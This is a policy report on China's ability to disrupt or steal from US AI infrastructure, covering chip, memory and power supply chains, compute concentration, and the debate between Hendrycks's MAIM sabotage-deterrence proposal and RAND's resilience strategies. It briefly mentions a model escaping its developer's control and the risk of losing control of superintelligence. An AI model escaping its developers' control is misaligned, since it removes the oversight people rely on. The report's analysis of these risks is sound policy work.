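# China's ability to threaten US AI infrastructure, and what it means for American policy

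## AI infrastructure and what it means to hold it at risk

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, power supply, networks and factories that companies need to train and run advanced AI. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but many of the parts come from elsewhere, and some come from China, the main American rival in AI. American officials and analysts therefore ask how far the Chinese state could disrupt or destroy this infrastructure. They also ask whether that ability should change how the United States builds AI infrastructure, whose parts it buys, and how hard it pushes towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

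### From minerals to models

The supply chain begins with minerals. Chips, servers and power equipment need copper and aluminium in bulk, and small amounts of other materials such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets. Several countries mine these materials, but far fewer refine them. China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its share is highest for gallium, at 99% of primary output according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987, but its industry used only about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, worth about $11 million at that year's import prices.

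American companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips alone supplied over 66% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that produces most of the public estimates of AI's growth.) These companies send their designs to be manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication capacity, Epoch AI estimates, and makes nearly all leading AI chips. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. TSMC in turn depends on a Dutch firm, ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

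An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging have less slack than processor manufacturing. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. The rest of that output went into phones, personal computers and other goods. If some processor lines stopped, AI firms could outbid phone makers for what the other lines produced. They could not do the same for memory because they already buy nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027.

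The finished chips go into AI data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of server racks and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute is the computing power available for AI, which depends on how many chips are in use and how good they are.

Each site needs electricity to match, which depends on equipment made abroad. Transformers, which raise and lower voltage between the power station and the user, are among the slowest items to get. Buyers wait up to four years for one, and imports were expected to supply 80% of the large high-voltage units in 2025, according to estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than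 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, as Zhou reports in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, and China also supplies over 40% of American battery imports. Batteries matter more to an AI site than to an ordinary data centre because its servers' demand can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. According to a Wood Mackenzie analyst, power companies have largely avoided Chinese transformers, while data centre builders have bought them to shorten the wait. The AI build-out may therefore depend more on Chinese equipment than the surrounding grid does.

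Some developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas capacity at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines are also scarce, so building a plant may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

The last link is the model itself. Training sets the values of the model's weights, a very large set of numbers stored as a computer file. The developer can keep copies in several places, so a model with a copy elsewhere survives a fire that destroys a data centre and its chips. The developer would still lose compute it needs to serve its users and train the next model, but it might be able to replace some of that compute in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, though their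 share is rising. In an emergency, they could try to rent more of the rest, or the government could direct it to them.

### Size and concentration

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. It is less certain than the US figure because smuggling supplies a good part of Chinese compute and nobody knows exactly how much. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip used as the common unit). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China had.

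That implies a Chinese total of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has nearly 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000. The Chinese site gets less than half as much compute per megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

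In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres worldwide, more of them in the United States than anywhere else. Five states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa) account for 37. The 99 sites can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing hardware, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The five largest sites are all American, range from 636 to 1,246 megawatts, and make up about 28% of the tracked capacity. These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about four in five of its site power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

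AI compute is less concentrated than chip fabrication. Colossus 2 has about 8% of the capacity tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the 86 sites tracked in September held only about 44% of the world's AI compute. Losing any one site, even the largest, would therefore probably remove well under a tenth of the world's AI compute, whereas losing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would stop nearly all new supply. This difference is shrinking a little because the biggest sites are growing faster than the total. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the amount of new compute sold each quarter doubles every nine months, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The largest site now under construction should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

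Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by 75% in 2026, which would bring it to roughly $700 billion. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

If sales of compute keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the chips delivered over the next twelve months will hold around one and a half times as much compute as all the AI chips now installed. An attacker who stopped deliveries to the United States for a year would then deprive it of more compute than one who destroyed every data centre it has today, leaving aside the buildings, the customers and the shock. For the same reason, the loss of a single site becomes a smaller setback each year, as long as new chips keep arriving.

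### Capability, effect and intent

A country holds something at risk when it has a standing, credible ability to damage it, whether or not it ever does. The term is used in nuclear strategy, where weapons are meant to influence an adversary without being launched. Applied to AI, the idea is that an American president who believes Beijing could disable the main US training sites may bargain differently, even if no site is ever disabled.

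The claim that China holds American AI infrastructure at risk raises three questions: whether China can damage it, whether the damage would matter, and whether Beijing would order an attack. People who make the claim often treat these as one question, but evidence on one is little help in answering the other two.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recounts how state-sponsored Chinese groups have broken into critical American networks and stayed there undetected for months or even years. This is good evidence of capability, but it does not show that an attack would delay American AI by a meaningful amount of time. A power cut that ruins a day's work at one site does real damage, but it has no strategic effect if the developer restarts from a saved copy the next morning. The effect of an attack depends on recovery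 time, meaning how long the victim needs to regain the lost compute or progress, relative to the size of the American lead. A six-week delay would be serious if the United States were two months ahead but trivial if it were two years ahead.

Whether China would attack American AI infrastructure depends on what its leaders fear from American AI and what retaliation they expect. Iran showed that it was willing to attack such targets when it struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States. China is not, so the strikes are much weaker evidence of what it would do. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, data centres are appealing targets because they are large, fixed and expensive, they depend on local power and water, and many other organisations fail when they fail. It adds that sites inside American borders have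 some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. That protection comes partly from distance and presumably also from fear of American retaliation, which deters China only as long as Beijing expects it.

A clear no to any of the three questions would make the threat ineffective, but uncertainty about the answers would not. Even if Beijing would never carry out the threat, it can still work if Washington cannot rule out an attack.

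### Denial, punishment and compellence

Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens, and a state can do this in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. If a data centre's operator can shift its work to other sites and keeps spare transformers in a warehouse, an attacker who expects to disrupt that work for only a few days has little reason to try. Deterrence by punishment leaves the data centre as fragile as before but threatens retaliation. For example, Washington might warn Beijing that it would respond to sabotage of a data centre by cutting large Chinese banks off from the dollar.

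Compellence is the attempt to force a rival to stop something it has already begun. Beijing would be doing this if it demanded that an American company halt a training run and kept disrupting the data centre until the run stopped. Strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, because a compelled government has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred one can claim it never meant to act.

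Under the proposed condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each power threatens to sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance. In theory this is deterrence, mostly by denial, because the sabotage would make the bid fail. But American companies are already building and training at full speed, and no clear line separates that work from a bid for superintelligence. A Chinese demand made late in the process would in practice be compellence, a demand that they stop what they are already doing, which is usually harder to achieve than deterrence.

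### Theft and disruption

China could also use its access to American AI companies to steal from them. IAPS lists both theft and sabotage as aims of a hostile state, and the same intrusion can serve either. Theft helps China catch up, while disruption slows the United States down without adding to China's own capabilities. The weights of a leading model take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, data and labour to produce, and a thief who gets them out can easily use them. Their size offers some protection, since terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed.

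Theft would not close the whole gap either. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and based on the shares given above, China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. China could use the model, but it would serve fewer users and train a successor more slowly.

Spies may well prefer stealing from an AI company to sabotaging it. Newer models soon replace old ones, so lasting access to the company is more valuable than a copy of any single model, and sabotage invites an investigation that would end that access. A Chinese intrusion into an AI company is therefore not necessarily preparation for an attack. But the preference could reverse if Beijing came to believe that the next American model would give the United States a permanent lead, and that China could not steal the model in time. Beijing would then have little reason to protect its access.

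Defences against theft and sabotage overlap too, which complicates any plan to keep the peace through mutual threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which countries slow AI down by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This largely requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Nobody has shown that a company could keep its security within that range, and an American developer trying only to stop Chinese spies from copying its models would be pushing towards the upper limit.

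## The view that China can block an American bid for superintelligence

The best-known case for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. They wrote partly to oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. They think rivals would sabotage any such project before it finished. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics.

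The reasoning in both works applies to any pair of rivals, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to force sooner. Their critics mostly consider the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, which is the case relevant to this report.

### From fear of domination to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state that alone had superintelligence would invent and field new weapons faster than others could counter them and, above all, find a way around nuclear deterrence. China's nuclear weapons protect it because some of them would survive an American attack. Superintelligence might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that now stay hidden, or design missile defences that could stop the surviving missiles. China would then depend on American promises of restraint, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe any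 great power would accept that.

Whether superintelligence could do this is disputed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Delaney thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might remain. But the argument depends only on Chinese leaders fearing the outcome enough to act. They would also have reason to fear that the United States would build a superintelligence and lose control of it, which would endanger China along with everyone else.

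One objection is that the American lead is too small for the US to dominate anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind and point out that progress from 2022 to 2025 came at a digestible pace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, could turn a small lead into a huge one. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that could run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is the labour of ten million people. Results would not grow nearly as much as labour, because experiments also need compute. But even if research went only ten times faster, a six-month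 lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

The argument also assumes that China would notice an American bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and that military cyber units prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. Because American analysts already discuss what superintelligence would mean for the balance of power, Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts do too. Secrecy would also be difficult, because very large data centres are visible to satellites and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Epoch AI's public tracking of data centres supports the claim that the buildings are hard to hide, but it is less useful for determining what happens inside them. Whether China could tell an ordinary training run from a bid for superintelligence is a harder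 question, which we return to when discussing China's willingness to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to defend. They say the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that fixing these problems would take time and money, and a company that tried would fall behind its competitors.

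The argument about chips is stronger than the one about data centres, because advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan while American AI compute is spread across many sites. A reader made a similar objection in the discussion below *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary that Hendrycks published with the paper, arguing that cyberattacks disable things for days or weeks and that the United States has dozens of large campuses run by different companies. Disrupting a single training run would be easier, since a run uses a few sites at most, but the developer could restart it, perhaps elsewhere.

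Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would disable a bid for dominance before it succeeded. Delaney's reconstruction of the argument adds the premise that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The argument needs this premise because one act of sabotage would not end the American project for good. The United States could repair the damage and carry on, so China would have to keep attacking, and the outcome would depend on how much each side was willing to risk.

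### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The descriptive claim is that great powers can already cripple each other's AI projects and have good reason to, so MAIM is the default. The normative claim is that governments should preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it more orderly, because this is better than leaving AI developers alone, relying on a voluntary halt that nobody could verify, or racing for monopoly.

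Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two claims. A commenter defending the paper below their article agreed that it could have been clearer, and Delaney later wrote that it defends both. The meaning of "MAIM" does shift. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it for the situation that already exists, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja use it for a framework into which governments could redirect the impulse to sabotage, given the right measures. In the interview, two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, not how China was thinking at the time.

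The descriptive claim is hard to test. American companies are still building at full speed, which might suggest that the threat of sabotage does not restrain them. Defenders of the claim can reply that no company has fully automated AI research yet, so none has crossed the threshold that would provoke an attack. That is a fair reply, but it means the claim will not get a real test until a company crosses that threshold, when the stakes will be high.

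Someone could accept that American AI infrastructure is vulnerable and still conclude that the United States should make it less so. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in effect take this position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Someone who prefers continued vulnerability has to think that a slower, shared path to superintelligence is safer than an American race for it, even after counting the risk that sabotage leads to war. Delaney notes that reasonable people will disagree about this because they differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be.

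### From espionage to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn how far a rival had got. If they did not like what they found, they could turn to covert sabotage, which degrades a project while looking like an ordinary fault. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical attacks on the facilities. In the worst case, states would threaten things their rival valued beyond AI.

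Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because states could disrupt a data centre by less hostile means. This makes the view more plausible, since few people think China would fire missiles at Texas over a training run, but many more would believe it would ruin one through a covert intrusion.

The gradual approach also lets a state use a minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow, while leaving time for talks. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point in reply to critics who say that nobody has defined the line in advance. But the need to communicate is in some tension with covert sabotage. If American engineers mistook the damage for a software fault, they would fix it and Washington would learn nothing about Chinese intentions. To send a message, Beijing would have to let Washington know, or at least strongly suspect,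 that the damage was deliberate.

If China moved from espionage to sabotage, it would also risk losing its access just when it most needed to know what the Americans were doing. Beijing would presumably want other sources of intelligence before taking that risk.

### Making the standoff more stable

Without safeguards, a government with poor intelligence might attack too early, or attack something that was never a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures that they think would make sabotage rarer and less dangerous.

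Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. Their main example is fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs would design their own successors. They concede that a threat against "AGI" would be too vague to influence what anyone does. A threat against automated research would be clearer, and it would not affect the ordinary uses of AI on which economies increasingly depend. Countries could still compete in robotics, drones and chipmaking.

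They would also build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the idea that each side should aim at the other's military bases and spare its population. If a data centre shares its power supply with a city, an attack on that supply also hurts the city's residents, which makes it much harder for their government not to retaliate. American developers have not followed this advice consistently. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis.

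Other measures would let rivals see more of each other's work. Hendrycks thinks the United States should do more espionage abroad. He also recommends that it develop better ways to disrupt foreign AI projects, so that its threats are believable without physical force. Over time, governments could replace some of the spying with agreed inspections. He cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War adversaries allowed surveillance flights over their territory. An inspector who sees enough to judge an AI project may also see enough to copy it, so *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests using AI inspectors that would read a project's code and report only whether it complied.

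The ability to sabotage is supposed to make such inspections possible. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt, or hurry to install monitoring equipment, without some pressure. A state that can disable its rival's project can demand to inspect it, and the rival may be less afraid of a surprise attack if it knows its project can be inspected. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that simple forms of MAIM need no treaty, but they think the more stable forms would need verification and enforcement.

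More controversially, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* advises states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals take the protection itself as a sign of hostile intent. It recommends security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and treats security against a superpower as much less important. Whether the United States should accept this advice depends on how much protection it could achieve, which this report discusses later.

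Hendrycks and Khoja hope this temporary approach will hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify. Hendrycks told Frazier that fully automated research might go ahead multilaterally, with clear sharing of the benefits, but only much later.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Hendrycks says he chose the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, or mutual assured destruction, though the two work quite differently. Under MAD, neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

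MAD is deterrence by punishment. An American president who considers a nuclear attack on China must expect China to hit back, so China needs to know who attacked it and have enough surviving weapons to respond (a second-strike capability). Under MAIM, China would instead disable the American project while it was still under way, which is deterrence by denial.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including clear attribution and retaliatory forces that survive a first strike, and find that MAIM has none of them in the same form. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need these two features. They argue that China would not need a second strike because it would be acting first, and that the United States would not need to know who had sabotaged its project because a project that keeps failing is a poor investment whoever is responsible.

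The reply is right about what denial needs, but it leaves out how the United States could respond. Washington could threaten to punish sabotage, and fear of retaliation could stop China from carrying it out, even if MAIM itself does not rest on retaliation. Attribution would then matter a great deal, because Washington would have to know whom to punish, and China would be safer if its role stayed hidden. China's nuclear second-strike capability would matter too, because it limits how far the United States could go in response.

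Hendrycks and Khoja call this approach pre-emption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually use "pre-emption" for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and "prevention" for stopping a more distant danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "prevention", which is more accurate because a training run is not an attack. The comparison with Iran shows that states do use force to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous technology. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do to the United States, because the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

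The difference affects who would count as the aggressor. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They admit that few governments see it that way yet. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, much as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but until they do, most of the world would see a Chinese attack on an American data centre as an attack on a private business, and Beijing would have to take that into account.

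### Does the threat give a state any reason to stop?

Rehman and colleagues also objected to the logic of the threat itself. They argued that the United States would lose its project whether it gave in and halted or carried on and was sabotaged by China. Because the two outcomes are about equally bad, it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, similarly argues that a threat has to outweigh what the threatened state hopes to gain.

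How likely sabotage must be to deter the United States depends on how much worse being sabotaged is than stopping. Let *V* be the value to the United States of winning the race, *D* the value of stopping, and *S* the value of carrying on and being sabotaged. The United States does better to stop if the probability of successful sabotage is greater than (*V* − *D*)/(*V* − *S*). When *S* equals *D*, as Rehman and colleagues suppose, this fraction is 1, so no threat short of certainty is enough to justify stopping. For example, if winning is worth 100 and both stopping and being sabotaged are worth 0, even a 5% chance of avoiding sabotage makes it worth carrying on. But if being sabotaged is worth −25, the United States should stop once the probability of successful sabotage passes 80%.

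The objection depends on how close *S* and *D* are. Burning down American data centres would leave the United States worse off than stopping, because a country that stops can still use its data centres for other things. If China merely spoils a training run, the damage is close to what the United States would have lost by stopping. The objection is therefore strongest against mild, covert sabotage, the kind China could most plausibly carry out, and weakest against physical destruction, which would be far more likely to start a war.

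Hendrycks and Khoja mostly argue instead that the threat would be useful even if a state were determined to pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences. They say the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it kept protecting itself and refused to talk, its rivals would know that it meant to dominate them and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, but harsher attacks are presumably among them, and by then the aim of avoiding a dangerous confrontation has largely failed.

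Their better point is that the United States has an alternative to racing or stopping: it could keep developing AI by less dangerous methods, with people still directing the research. Suppose this slower path is worth 40 and China would leave it alone. The other values stay as in the first example, where stopping and being sabotaged are both worth 0. The United States should then avoid fully automated research if the probability of sabotage exceeds 60%. The threat can therefore deter the United States without being certain, even though sabotage would leave the country no worse off than stopping would.

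Hendrycks and Khoja get that result only if China is frightened enough to attack one kind of American AI project but leaves the slower path alone. China would have to be able to tell the two methods apart and tolerate American progress that might still end in superintelligence, only later. If it threatened the slower path as well, the United States would have no reason to prefer that path.

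## The view that the threat is too weak, and resilience the better answer

Sceptics accept that China could damage American AI infrastructure, but doubt that it could do enough damage, at the right moment, to control what the United States builds. Most would also rather make the infrastructure harder to disrupt than leave it exposed to reassure Beijing.

Much of this criticism comes from a few people at RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published their commentary in March 2025, the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr and Mueller have since proposed alternatives, Mazarr in the early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Mueller, with David Frelinger, in the AGI Rideout strategy. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that some of their own points build on the RAND commentary. The sceptical works are therefore closer to one developing argument than to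 several independent findings.

### Too many targets and no clear moment to strike

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. How much this matters depends on China's goal. Stopping American AI altogether would take an enormous attack. Even if every large site that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026 were lost, more than half of the world's AI compute would remain.

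The large number of data centres is therefore good evidence that China could not end American AI progress by striking them. It is weaker evidence that China could not delay a single training run, which uses only a few sites, and no evidence about the supply of new chips.

Timing is the other difficulty. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If China waited too long, the United States might already have an AI that could prevent the attack. Each government would therefore watch the other obsessively and might strike because it had misread something. The RAND commentary called the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that rivals would find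 it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

The criticisms that sabotage is too weak to matter and that threatening it is very dangerous are somewhat in tension. They can both be true of an attack that would start a war without stopping the American project, such as a missile strike on a few data centres. A covert cyberattack that spoiled a week's work would be unlikely to start a war, so the warning about a hair trigger applies mainly to the most escalatory attacks.

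### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. A government also knows which act it would retaliate against, can see the missiles coming and can be almost certain that its own would get through. Nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and each side understands all this about the other.

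They think sabotage of AI projects lacks four of these features (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and that the other three are doubtful. American companies could approach superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to fight over. A developer might spread its training across many sites or hide it underground. Even if the work stayed in the open, Chinese analysts might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting model was. An attacker could disguise itself by imitating another country's methods. An attack might also fail, because companies can rebuild data centres or move their training.

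Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington could deter the sabotage itself. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply, covered in the previous section, is that MAIM works by prevention and so does not depend on the nuclear analogy. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions have often not quite matched reality.

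Prevention requires better information and more reliable attacks than retaliation does. A government that retaliates only has to notice that someone has attacked it, whereas China would have to work out in advance which American project was about to produce superintelligence. Partial failure also matters more. If only one Chinese warhead in ten reached its target, the damage to the United States would still be terrible, and fear of it would still deter Washington. But if Chinese sabotage disabled only some of a project's sites, the project might continue.

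Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply on red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This suggests that vague threats can deter. The example is not conclusive, since a country at peace with the United States has little reason to black it out. Everyone would also recognise such an attack, whereas American companies are automating their research bit by bit, and it is much less clear when that would cross a line.

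### Smooth progress can still be fast

Mazarr's alternative rests on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly and probably over a longer period than some people predict. AI might far exceed people at one kind of work but bring smaller gains in biology or strategic decision-making, where causes interact in complex ways. Scientists would still have to check its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. If he is right, no single step would give the United States dominance, so none would give China a good reason to attack.

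An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and that AI should spread even faster because digital technology is relatively easy to copy. The competition would then have no end point, and a temporary lead would bring minimal rewards.

Events in 2026 support part of this forecast. AI has gradually taken over most of the coding at the leading companies and a growing share of their research. Progress has also been uneven. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which requires no laboratory or factory, but effects that depend on physical production have come more slowly.

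Mazarr's argument needs progress to be slow as well as smooth, and the slow pace is harder to reconcile with the forecast. Smooth progress can still be fast. Suppose American AI research accelerates steadily, doubling in speed every three months, and China follows the same path six months later. After a year, the American lead would equal more than four years of progress at the original pace, although research would never have sped up by more than about 26% in any one month. China could therefore fall far behind without ever seeing a sudden jump, though these numbers are only illustrative and a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the acceleration.

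It may also be possible to define a threshold. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, urges the United States to prepare for further automation of AI research by specifying when that automation is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed such a threshold would have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work. If American officials could define a threshold that outsiders could observe, China could adopt it as a red line.

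The strongest part of the forecast is the delay between better AI and greater military power. Mueller and the political scientist James Fearon discuss it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that even an AGI could not give a president high confidence of destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because nobody could test the plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its launchers at random. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, since an enemy could smuggle bombs in or deliver them by underwater drone. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and militaries would need more than a few years after that to integrate it. His date looks less certain after 2026, but faster research does not by itself shorten the time needed to build and test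 weapons.

Cyber weapons are an exception, because software does not have to be manufactured. Fearon accepts that a country might gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while, if its AI could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its rival's military communications, but he does not know whether this is realistic. Chinese leaders would not know either, and Mueller thinks their beliefs about American AI would matter more for stability than what that AI could actually do. Mazarr accepts that a belief in sudden, decisive advantages could tempt governments to attack, though he sees little sign that either the US or Chinese government holds it yet.

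### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects AI to produce a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or a model escaping its developer's control. Attacks on Chinese data centres would do little about most of these. He therefore proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which would prepare the United States to withstand such shocks while making a war over AI less likely.

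The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers both fear, including bioterrorism. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. American intelligence agencies would give AI a very high priority, so that officials were less likely to panic about Chinese progress. Continued investment would keep the United States from falling so far behind that it felt desperate. The most important element is resilience, which means dispersing, duplicating and defending AI infrastructure, and preparing the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters.

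Mazarr thinks resilience is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each superpower's ability to retaliate meant that neither could gain by attacking first. Dispersed data centres would similarly leave an attacker with little to gain. The analogy is limited, because a data centre that survives an attack can't be used to retaliate. The United States would need other ways to do that, and Mazarr wants it to keep a wide range of them.

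The promises not to attack are the weakest element. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for them to solve the problem on their own. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows why, using a simple Prisoner's Dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage, and a promise does not change those incentives.

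In game theory, cooperation is generally easier to sustain if the players expect to meet again and can catch each other cheating. The promises would be more believable if progress were gradual and neither country expected to win soon. If Beijing came to think that the next year would decide everything, it would have much less future cooperation to lose. Covert sabotage also makes the promises less believable, because a country that cannot tell an attack from an accident cannot reliably punish a broken promise.

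Resilience depends less on trust. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that protective measures work whatever the other side promises, and that most add little offensive power that could frighten a rival. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

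Protection also has drawbacks. The United States would have to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker could look for whatever remained unprotected. Mueller adds that making an attack likely to fail deters little if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying. This is a serious problem with cyberattacks, since China could keep trying even if resilience limited what each attempt achieved.

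### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. Their strategy would give the American AI industry a similar ability to keep working after an attack. It also includes developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that a Chinese breakthrough would be less likely to lead to war.

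Frelinger and Mueller want their strategy to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and to leave future presidents as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. At least in intention, their approach depends less than Mazarr's on a forecast of gradual progress.

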